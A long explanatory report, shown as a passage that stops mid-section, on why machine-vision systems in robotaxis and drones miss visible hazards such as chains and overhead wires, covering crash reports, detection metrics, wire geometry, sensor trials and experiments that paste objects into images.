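# Why machine vision misses visible hazards

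## What it means for a vision system to miss a hazard

Machine vision is the use of cameras and software, often with other sensors, to find and identify things in the surroundings. Driverless cars and drones depend on it to avoid obstacles, and street cameras depend on it to detect smoke. A missed hazard, or false negative, is a hazard in the sensor's view that the system does not output as a hazard. Some missed hazards are hard for anyone to see, but a miss is harder to explain when any passer-by could easily see the hazard.

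On a clear morning in April 2025, a driverless car turned right into a parking lot in Tempe, Arizona, and touched a metal chain hung across the entrance. The car belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and was moving at 2 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt, but the contact damaged the car and the pole that held the chain. Waymo's *Report 30270-10631* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, gives these facts but does not give a cause.

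Several causes are possible. The chain may have left too faint a trace in the sensor data. The software may have had a good trace but found no object in it, or found the chain in one frame and lost it in the next. It may also have had the chain's position throughout and still planned a path through it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) leaves the same question open, attributing earlier collisions with chains and gates to either the detection of these barriers or the response to them.

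### From the sensor to the brakes

A vision system can detect a hazard only if the hazard shows up in the sensor data. A camera records light as a grid of pixels. Waymo's cars also carry lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Glare or fog can remove the contrast between an object and its background, and software cannot restore what the camera never recorded. It can, however, detect that visibility is poor, then slow the car or warn the driver. NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based system that steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision, fails to do this when visibility drops. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency had reports of nine incidents that might be tied to the problem, including one fatal crash. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when the agency asked Tesla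 for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

The sensor data then goes to a neural network, software whose numerical weights engineers have adjusted until its outputs match the labels people gave to many example images. A detection network turns an image into a list of candidates, each with a box around part of the image, a label such as "pedestrian" and a score, usually between 0 and 1. The network can miss a hazard by producing no candidate where the hazard is, or by producing one with a score so low that the system discards it.

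A tracker links the surviving candidates from frame to frame, so forty separate boxes around a van become one van with a position and a speed. If the van drops out of the detections for long enough, the tracker deletes it. In several crashes in the Tesla investigation, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path", according to NHTSA, as quoted by Just Auto. These are two different failures. A detector that never responds to a vehicle may need more training images of such vehicles, whereas a tracker that drops vehicles may need to keep an object's track for longer after the last detection.

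Driving software also has to forecast where each tracked object will go. In a notice about an earlier Waymo recall, NHTSA described software that might wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle. A car can track a towed vehicle's current position correctly and still steer into its path.

The last stage is the output, which is an action in a car and an alarm or a sentence in a system that only watches. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) acknowledges that on faster roads the company's cars "may slow but not stop" even after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) describes a less clear case, in which a car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over. One condition for such a collision was that the perception software had assigned the pole "a low damage score". Waymo does not define the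 term there, but it suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. So the software had found the pole but misjudged it. Whether that counts as a missed hazard depends on whether the system only has to find the object or also has to mark it as something to avoid.

A car can hit something its vision system has detected. When a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco in 2023, the company's initial review found that the system had correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it (Guzman, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*, 2023). This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because a dog can run out too late for any driver to avoid it. A July 2025 collision in Los Angeles is more puzzling. According to Waymo's *Report 30270-11467*, the car stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking-lot entrance, then moved forward at low speed and hit it.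 The stop suggests that the software had detected the arm. The tracker may have lost it afterwards, or the planning software may have treated the way as clear for some other reason.

Video from outside the car cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so investigators ask for the car's internal records. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), a letter about 31 incidents involving Waymo cars, the agency asked for an explanation of the software's decision-making in each one. It also wanted video of the 30 seconds before contact, with synchronized renderings of the software's planned path and the movements it had predicted for other road users. If those did not explain the behaviour, Waymo was to add views of the perception and planning data. Few public crash reports include such records, so a reader can often tell that a car hit a visible object but not at which stage the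 software failed.

### Three kinds of model

Many detectors have a closed label set, a list of object classes that their developers fix before training. COCO, a public image collection long used to train and compare detectors, has labels for 80 classes, including fire hydrants and parking meters but not chains, cables or utility poles. During training, a candidate detection that matches no labelled box counts as an error, so each photograph with an unlabelled chain pushes the network slightly towards treating chains as background. To work around this, developers of driving systems can add a catch-all class for obstacles, use lidar to find anything that stands up from the road, or compute an anomaly score, which measures how poorly a pixel fits every class in the training data.

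An open-vocabulary detector searches an image for whatever a text prompt names. The model converts the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and does the same for each region of the image. Training on images paired with text places the vector for a phrase close to the vectors for pictures of what it describes. A region's score depends on how close its vector is to the prompt's. An operator can therefore type "chain across a driveway" and get candidate regions without retraining the model, but somebody has to think to name the chain first. The match may also be poor if chains across driveways were rare in the training data, or if their captions mentioned only the house.

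A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It converts the image into a sequence of vectors, similar to those used for words, and passes them to a large language model. A user can ask whether it is safe to drive on without naming any hazard, so the system doesn't need a predefined list of hazards. The answer is usually in sentences, without a bounding box or a score. If the answer omits the chain, the image encoder may have lost it, or the encoding may have included it but the language model wrote about the parked cars instead. Asking about the chain directly helps distinguish these two failures, but not conclusively, because a model can answer "yes" to a leading question even when there is no chain.

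### Counting misses and false alarms

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew around the same objects. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union:

intersection over union = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ area the two boxes cover together

A detection's score is the area where the detector's box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Identical boxes score 1, separate boxes score 0, and a common rule accepts a detection at 0.5 or more. If a car's true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the detector places a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 9,000 pixels and the combined area is 11,000, so the detection passes with a score of 0.82. If a horizontal wire's true box is 200 pixels long and 4 pixels high and the detector's box is 2 pixels too low, the overlap is 400 pixels and the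 combined area is 1,200, so the score is only 0.33. Under the rule, this counts as both a missed wire and a false alarm, which is a report of a hazard where there is none, even though the detector found the wire. Published figures for thin objects may therefore include misses and false alarms that are really small errors in box position.

Two further measures describe how well a detector does over a whole set of images:

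detection rate = hazards found ÷ hazards present

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

Both depend on the confidence threshold, the score above which a candidate counts as a detection. In an invented example, a set of 100 images contains ten hazards. The detector proposes a candidate for nine of them, with scores of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.77, 0.71, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.35. The tenth hazard, a chain, gets no candidate. The detector also proposes nine candidates where there is no hazard, one with a score of 0.74 and eight with scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

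| Confidence threshold | Hazards found | Hazards missed | False alarms | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 60% | 86% (6 of 7) |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 90% | 50% (9 of 18) |

Lowering the threshold recovers three hazards and adds eight false alarms. The system misses the chain at both settings and would miss it at any other, because the network proposes nothing for it. Tuning can help with a hazard that the network scores too low, but detecting one like the chain requires a different network, different training data or another sensor.

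The example also makes the detector look better than it would on real roads, where fewer than one image in ten shows a hazard. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour. At nine false alarms per 100 images, the detector would raise 3,240 false alarms in an hour that might contain only one real hazard, and no car could brake for all of them.

Developers can use the tracker to reduce false alarms, for instance by ignoring any object that does not appear in three consecutive frames. Stray detections seldom recur in the same place, so this removes most false alarms, but it also removes some real hazards. If a detector found a given hazard in 60% of frames, and each frame were independent, the chance of finding it in three particular consecutive frames would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%. At 90% per frame, it would be 73%. A car approaching a hazard gets many chances to detect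 it in three consecutive frames, but neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses the hazard in one will tend to miss it in the next.

False alarms can also cause harm, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) records an investigation into rear-end collisions that followed unexpected sudden braking by the automated cars of Zoox, another US robotaxi company. Such braking can have causes other than false detections, but a developer who lowers a detection threshold has to plan for more sudden braking.

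### Salient hazards and expected hazards

In its 2024 letter to Waymo, NHTSA wrote that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". A competent driver notices such objects in two different ways, through salience and context. Salience is how strongly something stands out from its surroundings to a human observer. A sofa on a motorway is salient because it is large and strange. Context is the surrounding scene, which makes some objects more likely than others. Wires against a grey sky may be almost invisible, but a person who sees a row of utility poles expects wires between them and looks for them, or keeps clear without ever seeing one.

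Two collisions in San Francisco show that one cue to a hazard can be present when another is weak. Waymo's *Report 30270-5318* (2023) describes a car that was leaving a parking lot in the evening when it drove into a chain between a road sign and a temporary pole, and the tension pulled the sign down. A chain doesn't stand out much after dark, but two uprights beside a parking-lot exit suggest that something may hang between them. Waymo's *Report 30270-10602* describes a car that, at 1:29 a.m., hit a cord that somebody had draped across a road and attached to a plastic chair in the opposite lane. Drivers have little reason to expect a cord across a street, but the chair is strange enough that a person might have slowed down for it and then seen the cord.

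Nothing built into a detector makes it use an object's striking appearance or its context. Training rewards agreement with the labelled boxes, so how striking an object looks to people matters only if it affected what they labelled. A bright orange object outside the label set can score as low as a patch of asphalt. The network can learn from context when that helps it match the labels, for example because cars appear on roads and boats on water in the training images. But if nobody labelled the wires, nothing in training leads it to connect poles with wires. Learned context can also lower the score of an object in an unusual place, which is where many hazards are.

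Vision-language models probably learn some of what people find salient, because people wrote many of the captions used in training and tend to mention what struck them. The training text also includes the fact that utility poles carry wires. But a model that can use this fact to explain what poles are for may still fail to apply it to a photograph of a street, and leave the overhead wires out of its description.

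## Thin wires and small obstacles: geometry and sensor trials

A model can describe or ignore an overhead wire only if the wire appears in its image. At the distances that matter for drone flight, a wire is often less than one pixel wide, and lidar and radar have different difficulties with wires. Researchers have built drones that avoid wires little more than a millimetre thick, but have mostly tested them in small trials, flying them at wires whose positions the researchers knew.

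### The width of a wire in the image

Light from the two edges of a wire crosses at the camera's lens and lands on the sensor behind it. The wire and its image therefore form two triangles of the same shape, one in front of the lens and one behind, and the ratio of image width to focal length equals the ratio of the wire's diameter to its distance:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × diameter ÷ distance

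The focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle. For a camera with a 60-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, the focal length is 960 ÷ 0.577, or about 1,663 pixels. A cable 10 mm thick at a distance of 50 m then appears 1,663 × 0.01 ÷ 50, or about 0.33, pixels wide.

A slow drone does not need to detect the cable from so far away. If it flies at 10 m/s, takes 1 second to react and brakes at 5 m/s², it covers 10 m before it starts to brake and another 10 m while braking. It therefore needs 20 m to stop, and at that distance the cable is 0.83 pixel wide. The table gives the same calculation for other speeds.

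| Speed | Stopping distance | Width of a 10 mm cable at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7.5 m | 2.2 pixels |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 0.83 pixel |
| 15 m/s | 37.5 m | 0.44 pixel |
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 0.28 pixel |

A camera with twice as many pixels across doubles these widths, but the software then has four times as many pixels to process. Researchers often run wire detectors on smaller images instead. *Wire Detection using Synthetic Data and Dilated Convolutional Networks* (Madaan, Maturana and Scherer, 2017) used images of 640 by 480 pixels, and *UCorr* (Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk, 2025) rescaled its images to 853 by 480. Shrinking the example camera's image to 853 pixels across reduces the cable's width at 20 m from 0.83 pixel to 0.37.

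The formula also helps rule out thinness as a cause. The Waymo car that touched a chain in Tempe was moving at 2 miles per hour (0.9 m/s) and could have stopped within 2 m. If the chain was 20 mm thick, it would have been 17 pixels wide at that distance in the example camera's image. Waymo's cameras may differ, but a chain that close should show up clearly on a clear morning, so the more likely cause is how the software processed the sensor data.

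### Faint lines in a neural network

A pixel records the average brightness of its patch of the scene. A cable that fills a third of the patch changes the pixel's value by a third of the difference between cable and background. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a dark cable might have a brightness of 50. In front of an even sky at 200, the pixel reads 150, and simple software can find a line of such pixels. In front of trees at 90, the pixel reads 77, a drop of only 13, and neighbouring leaves can easily differ by more. If the cable straddles two pixels evenly, each shows half the drop.

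Most image networks then shrink the image as it passes through their layers, so that later layers can cover a larger part of the scene. A common method is pooling, which replaces each two-by-two block of values with a single value. If that value is the average, a line one pixel wide loses half its contrast at every step, leaving 1/32 after five steps. If it is the maximum, a strong response survives but loses its exact position. Real networks lose less contrast than averaging alone would remove, because the layers between the pooling steps can learn to amplify thin lines.

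Madaan and colleagues expected pooling to harm wire detection, so they designed networks that mostly avoid it. These networks use dilated convolutions, filters that read values spaced apart, to cover a wider area of the image without shrinking it. Each network was scored by average precision, the mean precision over all possible detection rates, where 1 is perfect. The five designs they selected scored between 0.67 and 0.73, while four established networks that shrink the image more scored between 0.57 and 0.64. This fits their argument, but the networks also differed in other ways. Their highest-scoring design of all, at 0.75, contained a pooling step, but it also had more than 13 times as many adjustable weights as a design without pooling that scored 0.72.

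A test by Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk isolates the effect better. Their network, UCorr, shrinks the image and then enlarges it, with skip-connections that carry detailed early features past the shrunken stage. Removing these connections lowered precision by 92.6% relative to the full network but raised the detection rate by 15.6%. The reduced network apparently still responded to the wires but marked far too wide an area around them, which is nearly as bad as a miss for a drone looking for a gap between two wires.

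Training adds a further bias because nearly all pixels are background. In the footage that Madaan and colleagues used for testing, wires made up 4.9% of the pixels, so a network that never reported a wire would still classify 95.1% of them correctly. To counter this, Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk weighted errors on wire pixels 20 times as heavily as errors on background pixels, which reduces misses but encourages false alarms. Even 4.9% is a large share, because a single wire one pixel thick, running the full width of a 640 by 480 pixel image, fills only 0.2% of it. The test footage must therefore show many wires at once, or wires with labels several pixels thick, and a good score on it may not mean that a network can detect a single distant cable.

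These networks output a mask, the set of pixels they assign to wires. A small offset lowers overlap scores as much for thin masks as for thin boxes. If a mask 2 pixels wide lies 1 pixel to the side of the true one, the intersection over union is 0.33.

Pixel counts also don't show how many whole wires a network missed. A network that finds 60% of wire pixels may have found every wire, but with gaps, which a drone could cope with, or it may have missed four wires in ten entirely. Madaan and colleagues considered counting whole wires but decided against it because the result depends on arbitrary choices, such as how long a fragment has to be to count as a detection.

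### Training on artificial wires

Photographs with labelled wires are scarce because someone has to trace each wire by hand. In 2017 the only public set of a useful size was the USF dataset, from which Madaan and colleagues took 2,035 frames for training and 1,421 for testing. To get more, they drew wires with a ray-tracing program, which calculates how light falls on a three-dimensional model. They made some wires straight and others sagging, varied their material, number, spacing and lighting, and superimposed them on 67,702 frames from 154 flight videos found online.

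One of Madaan and colleagues' designs had an average precision of 0.43 when trained on artificial wires alone, 0.70 on real frames alone and 0.72 on both. Training on about two thousand real frames worked better than training on 67,000 artificial ones, at least when the test frames came from the same collection as the real training frames. The researchers thought this collection was small and rather simple. The network trained only on artificial wires seemed to work well on other flight videos, but these had no labels, so the researchers could judge the result only by eye.

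Later researchers continued to use artificial data. In *LS-Net*, Nguyen, Jenssen and Roverso (2019) rendered power lines because they too lacked large labelled collections. Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk found no real aerial footage with both labelled wires and precise distances, so they trained and tested UCorr on their own simulated collection of 380 drone flights and 38,000 frames, setting aside 40 flights for the final test.

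UCorr found 60.5% of the wire pixels in those flights, and 24.7% of the pixels it marked were wire. Its average precision was 0.451, compared with 0.419 for U-Net, a standard network, and 0.077 for the design by Madaan and colleagues, which had scored above 0.7 on the USF frames. Because that design's two scores differ so much, neither is a good guide to how it would perform elsewhere, such as on a particular street. Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk had not yet tried UCorr on real images or a real drone.

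### Distance from two views

To steer around a wire, a drone needs to know roughly how far away it is. A stereo camera works this out from two cameras side by side. A nearby point appears in different positions in the two images, and the difference, called disparity, shrinks with distance:

distance = distance between the cameras × focal length in pixels ÷ disparity

*DROAN* (Dubey, Madaan and Scherer, 2018) describes a drone with such a camera. The disparity was 35.6 pixels for a point at 5 m and 3.5 pixels at 50 m. In tests with a chequered board, the measured disparity was typically off by 0.23 pixel. Because the error in distance grows with the square of the distance, this amounts to about 3 cm at 5 m and more than 3 m at 50 m.

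Stereo vision cannot measure the distance to a horizontal wire at any range. With side-by-side cameras, the software matches each point in the left image to the same point in the right image by searching along one row of pixels. A vertical pole crosses the row at one place, so the match is easy. A horizontal wire runs along the row, and each piece of it looks like the next, so many positions match equally well and the disparity is unknown. Dubey and colleagues note that a wire across the drone's path and parallel to the line between the cameras can go completely undetected. Most overhead wires are close to horizontal. Placing one camera above the other would solve this for horizontal wires but create the same problem for vertical ones.

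Dubey and colleagues instead used a neural network to find wires in images from a single camera. A single image gives no direct measure of distance, so their software assumed that every wire was between 4 m and 20 m away and treated that whole zone as blocked. It then narrowed the zone by combining views from several positions. It also discarded every pixel with a confidence below 0.95 and removed small isolated patches, because stray patches could make the drone fly erratically or leave it with no path.

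A year earlier, Madaan and colleagues had written that missed wires do much more harm than false alarms. That is true of a single encounter, but a drone that blocks a 16-metre-deep zone for every false alarm soon has nowhere to fly. The high threshold makes the system usable, but probably also makes it miss the faintest wires.

UCorr estimates distance by comparing the current frame with the previous one, since near objects shift more between frames than far ones as the drone moves. In the simulated flights, its estimates of the distance to a wire were off by 56% of the true distance on average, compared with 13% for the scene as a whole. For a wire 20 m away, 56% is about 11 m. U-Net, which uses only one frame, had an error of 61% on wires, so the second frame helped only a little. Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk acknowledge that the method gets little information about distance when the drone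 hovers or moves slowly, because the two frames are then almost the same.

A wire directly ahead poses a similar problem even at full speed, and comparing frames works worst for wires in this position. Objects to the side drift outwards in the image as a drone approaches, but an object on a collision course stays in place and only grows. This growth is visible for a house but not for a cable that widens from 0.4 to 0.5 pixel. Any shift along the cable's length is also invisible because all of it looks alike.

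### Gaps between laser beams

Lidar measures distance directly, but its pulses can miss a wire. Many lidars sweep a stack of beams around, so their measurements fall on separate scan lines. If neighbouring lines are 0.4 degrees apart, the gap between them is 14 cm wide 20 m away, and a horizontal wire 10 mm thick can lie in the gap without reflecting any pulse.

Even when a laser pulse reaches the wire, most of its light passes by because the beam spreads with distance. If the beam is 60 mm wide at 20 m, a 10 mm wire across its middle intercepts about a fifth of the light. At 50 m, the beam is 150 mm wide and the wire intercepts less than a tenth. The remaining light may return from a wall or a tree behind the wire, and software that keeps only the strongest echo then records that object instead of the wire. *Amplitude Modulated Sensors Could Save Pilots*, an article on laser rangefinders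 for aircraft, explains that the wire also scatters the light it intercepts, so few photons return to the sensor.

A lidar's advertised range is therefore a poor guide to how far away it can detect wires. Carnegie Mellon's *Obstacle avoidance* describes two small aircraft with different laser scanners. One scanner, a commercial model with a range of 30 m, could not detect wires. The other, which the university built, had a range of 400 m and detected wires at 50 m. Makers of automated cars have long disputed whether a car needs lidar as well as cameras, but Waymo's collisions with chains show that a car with lidar can still hit a thin obstacle.

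Some newer lidars move their beams in a pattern that fills the gaps over time. *Avoiding dynamic small obstacles with onboard sensing and computating on aerial robots* (2021) describes one that traces a rosette. A bar 9 mm thick appeared in its data only after 20 milliseconds and became clearer as more pulses accumulated. This delay matters little, because a drone flying at 10 m/s covers only 20 cm in that time.

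Drones with lidar have since avoided wires in flight. In *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a drone limited to 2 m/s passed through an indoor course of boxes and 10 mm wires. A commercial camera-based drone had failed to avoid wires of this kind in earlier work. The University of Hong Kong (HKU, 2025) announced a much faster drone, SUPER, which flies at more than 20 m/s and avoids obstacles as thin as 2.5 mm. According to heise online's *Chinese drone autonomously avoids obstacles at 72 km/h*, commercial models such as DJI's Mini 4 Pro have trouble with such thin obstacles even at much lower speeds.

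HKU gives the range of SUPER's lidar as 70 m, but not the distance at which it detected a 2.5 mm wire. The drone plans two paths at once, a fast one that may cross unexplored space and a backup that stays within space known to be free. *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025), the paper on SUPER, reports that this planning method had a failure rate 35.9 times lower than the methods it was compared with. The backup path protects the drone from obstacles in space it has not yet scanned, but it may not protect against a wire that the lidar missed during a scan, because the software could have marked the space around that wire as free.

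### Radar echoes from a wire

A millimetre-wave radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and detects their echoes. A smooth metal wire reflects waves of this length rather like a mirror. It sends a strong echo back from the point nearest the radar, where the beam meets it at a right angle, and reflects most of the other waves away from the radar.

Malle and Ebeid (2026), in *Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance*, measured which point on a power line a radar detects by hovering a drone in front of the line and slowly turning it. When the radar pointed within about 30 degrees of the perpendicular, the detected point was roughly the nearest point on the wire. At larger angles, the detected point moved along the wire towards where the radar was pointing. Their avoidance software treats every detection as the nearest point. If a detection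 is 40 degrees away from the nearest point, as seen from the drone, the true clearance is about a quarter less than the software calculates.

Radar also returns few points. Malle and Ebeid's *Autonomous Power Line Tracking using mmWave Radar* describes radar data on power lines as much sparser than lidar data. One detection is enough to turn away from a wire, but it doesn't show which way the wire runs.

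The newer system used six radars on a small quadcopter to detect wires in every direction. The researchers flew it at a disused stretch of power line about 35 m long, with three conductors 20 mm thick and a fourth 10 mm thick. The forward radar, a long-range model, usually detected the line from more than 10 m away, and the others from about 7 m. In a separate flight, the drone avoided a steel wire 1.2 mm thick, the thinnest the researchers had.

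A range of 10 m is half the stopping distance in the earlier example, yet Malle and Ebeid report avoidance at speeds upwards of 10 m/s. This is possible because the radars deliver new data ten times a second, which lets the drone react in much less than a second, and because the drone doesn't have to stop. When a wire comes within braking distance, it slows to a medium speed and then steers around the wire. The speed is not entirely clear, however, because the report gives two figures for the flight it illustrates in most detail, 5 m/s in the text and upwards of 10 m/s in the caption.

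Malle and Ebeid describe only a handful of flights, and they don't report how many they attempted or how many wires the drone failed to detect. Laboratory measurements had also shown narrow blind spots between the radars. The drone still avoided the line when it approached at an oblique angle, so Malle and Ebeid suggest that the laboratory set-up may have caused these blind spots. One successful flight is weak evidence for that, because the wire may have stayed outside the blind spots.

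### Event cameras and ultrasound

Each pixel in an event camera reports changes in brightness as they happen, rather than contributing to a whole picture. When a thin wire moves across the view, its leading edge produces a band of events of one sign, and its trailing edge produces a band of the opposite sign close behind. In *Skyshield*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this pattern to look for threads far thinner than a power line, testing it on a 0.86 mm steel wire and a 0.33 mm kite string. At 5 m, the string would be 0.11 pixel wide in the example camera's image.

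Their software first filters out noise, which removes over 80% of the events. It then builds an image in which each pixel is bright if it has just reported an event and fades exponentially afterwards. A small neural network marks the lines in this image. Training penalizes the network for drawing them too thick.

Zhang and colleagues scored the result with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the true and predicted masks divided by the sum of their areas. The network averaged 0.71, while two traditional line-finding methods scored 0.12 and 0.13. Processing took 21 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 10 m/s travels 21 cm.

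They also tested other sensors on the two threads. A depth camera and a lidar detected neither, and an ordinary 3,840 by 2,160 pixel camera recorded only faint traces that the background easily hid. The lidar was a Mid360, which SUPER also carries, according to Born to Engineer's *High speed autonomous drone achieves 45 mph*. The thinnest object it can detect may therefore be between 0.86 mm and 2.5 mm thick, but this is only a rough guess without the distances in both tests.

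The three-page poster on Skyshield reports neither the distance to the threads nor any flight in which a drone avoided one. An event camera also depends on movement across its view, so a string directly ahead, which stays in the same place in the image, should produce few events unless the string or the drone shakes.

Ultrasound needs no light. *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots* (Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues, 2026) describes a 460-gram quadcopter that avoids obstacles with two ultrasound sensors that together use 1.2 milliwatts. Propeller noise drowns out the echoes. A foam shield blocks part of this noise, and a neural network called Saranga recovers the echoes from the remaining noise by comparing 32 successive measurements. In artificial fog with less than 0.75 m of visibility, the drone got past a set of boxes in 18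 of 20 flights.

With thin obstacles it succeeded in 17 of 21 flights (81%). The obstacles were plastic and aluminium poles 1.5 to 6 cm thick, so even the thinnest was one and a half times as thick as the 10 mm cable. Seven of them stood in an indoor flying space, some less than half a metre apart. With only 21 flights, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 92%.

Velmurugan and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. Thin poles reflect so little sound that the drone often detected them less than 40 cm away. At 1 m/s, 40 cm leaves 0.4 seconds, enough for about six steering updates. In other cases, the drone dodged one pole and its rear struck another it had just passed. The drone kept no map of obstacles behind it, so better sensing of the first pole would not have prevented this. Outdoors, it also had trouble with thin branches, and the researchers did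 not test it on wires.

### Test wires and street wires

In these trials the researchers knew a wire or pole was ahead, and they had usually chosen the background and direction of approach too. A delivery drone flying over a street spends most of its time with no wire nearby, so its operator needs to know how often it swerves or stops for nothing as well as how many wires it misses. None of the radar, event-camera or ultrasound trials gives a false alarm rate per hour of flight. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether the settings that detected the test wires would let a drone complete a delivery.

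The radar trials also used bare metal wires, which reflect radio waves strongly, whereas many street cables have a plastic sheath and some fibre-optic cables contain almost no metal. Velmurugan and colleagues found that a car radar failed to detect a thin plastic film 1 m away. Although a film is not a cable, this result is a reason to test radar on plastic cables and kite strings before relying on it to detect them.

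Surroundings also affect how easily a wire is detected. A disused power line in the open has little behind it, while the cable to a house may hang a metre from a wall or pass through a tree. The wall's lidar or radar echo can hide the wire's, and in a camera image the branches form many similar lines. The cable that an Amazon delivery drone hit in Waco, Texas, was in everyday surroundings like these, not at a test site. To predict performance in such places, a trial would need to include many kinds of cable, use locations the engineers had not seen while tuning the system, and count every miss.

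### Finding wires from their poles

Helicopter pilots learn to look for poles and pylons, assume that wires run between them, and cross high enough to clear the supports, because they cannot rely on seeing the wires. The geometry favours this approach for cameras too, because a pole 25 cm thick at 50 m is 8.3 pixels wide in the example camera's image, 25 times the width of the cable it carries.

Yet the wire detectors described above all start by looking for the wire itself. Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk review thirteen earlier methods, and by their description, none works out where a wire is from the poles. The older ones find edges in the image, join them into lines and filter out lines that don't look like wires. *Survey and Evaluation of Sensors for Overhead Cable Detection using UAVs* (Malle, Nyboe and Ebeid, 2021) reports that most drones that inspect power lines do follow the pylons,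 but by satellite positioning. This doesn't help with an unmapped cable, because the operator must already have the line's route.

A neural network might learn the connection between poles and wires without anyone programming it. One method in the review, from 2023, first scans the whole image for regions likely to contain wires, then searches those regions in detail. The dilated networks of Madaan and colleagues also improved as their view widened, with average precision rising from 0.50 to 0.70 in the smallest design. The wider view may have taken in poles, or it may just have helped the network follow a long line across the image. To test this, researchers could erase the poles from images and see whether the network still finds the wires, or erase the wires and see whether it still reports them.

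Some training data lacks the connection between poles and wires. Madaan and colleagues superimposed artificial wires on existing videos regardless of where any poles stood, so a network can't learn from these frames that a pole is a clue to a wire. Simulated streets in which wires run from pole to pole would be better, if they also included poles without wires. Lamp posts also stand in rows, often with their cables underground, and a drone that treated the space between every two posts as blocked would wrongly avoid many open streets.

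## Experiments that insert objects into scenes

A detector may miss a sofa in a photograph of a road because the sofa is small, badly lit or partly hidden, or because the training data contained few sofas on roads, and usually several of these explanations fit. To separate them, researchers edit an object into the image, then change its position, size or kind while leaving everything else alone. If the detector finds the sofa on the left of the road but not on the right, the sofa's shape and colour can't be the reason. Editing also lets researchers put thousands of objects on a busy road without endangering anyone. Its main weakness is that an edited object may look artificial, and the detector may be responding to that.

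### An elephant in a living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant from one COCO photograph into another that showed a living room. They moved the elephant around the room and, at each position, ran a detector trained on COCO, whose classes include elephants. At several positions the detector reported nothing where the elephant stood, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. A cup and a book also disappeared from the detections at some positions, and the label on a chair changed to couch.

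To measure how a pasted object affects detection of other objects, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels. At each position they matched the detector's boxes around the original objects with those from the unedited image and averaged the overlap, counting a lost or extra box as zero. The average fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions. Much of this was ordinary occlusion, because the pasted object often covered an original one. Where it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5%, although a person would expect zero.

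The paper gives no such figure for the pasted objects, so it shows that a detector can miss an elephant in plain view but not how often this happens. It also reports only detections with a score above 0.5, so the network may have proposed the elephant but given it a lower score.

### Why a pasted object can disappear

Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that most of these failures came from what they call feature interference. A detector classifies a box using features that the network computes from a wide area, including the background inside the box and some of the scene outside it. They illustrated this with a partly hidden cat that the detector YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra, changing only the pixels that did not belong to the cat. Blacking out everything outside the box left the label unchanged. When they also blacked out everything inside the box except the cat, the label became "cat".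 When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it became "dog".

Changes to distant objects may have a second cause. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object and then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily. If a pasted elephant hides part of a chair, the chair's box may get a lower score. A couch box that the chair's box previously suppressed can then survive and suppress another box, so the effect can spread across the image.

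They also considered the sharp outline of a pasted object, which looks unlike any natural edge, and pooling, which can make a network's output change when an object moves by a few pixels. Another possible cause was unfamiliar combinations of objects, such as elephants with books. To test this, they copied objects to a new place within the same photograph, which added no new kind of object. The detections still changed, so unfamiliar combinations cannot be the whole explanation.

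### Strange objects on real streets

Later researchers replaced cutting and pasting with inpainting, in which an image generator fills a masked area to match a text prompt and blends the result into its surroundings. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used two inpainting procedures to add unusual objects to images of streets.

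For the first procedure, the researchers took images from LostAndFound, a collection of street photographs with small obstacles on the road. They selected the 179 test images that had exactly one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels. They prompted the generator with up to four random nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, plus the word "hybrid", and had it paint over the original obstacle. They did this 20 times per image and discarded failures by hand, which left 3,539 images. For the second, they asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got mostly animals and household items. They painted these over objects on the road in NuImages, a collection of driving photographs, and kept 4,102 images.

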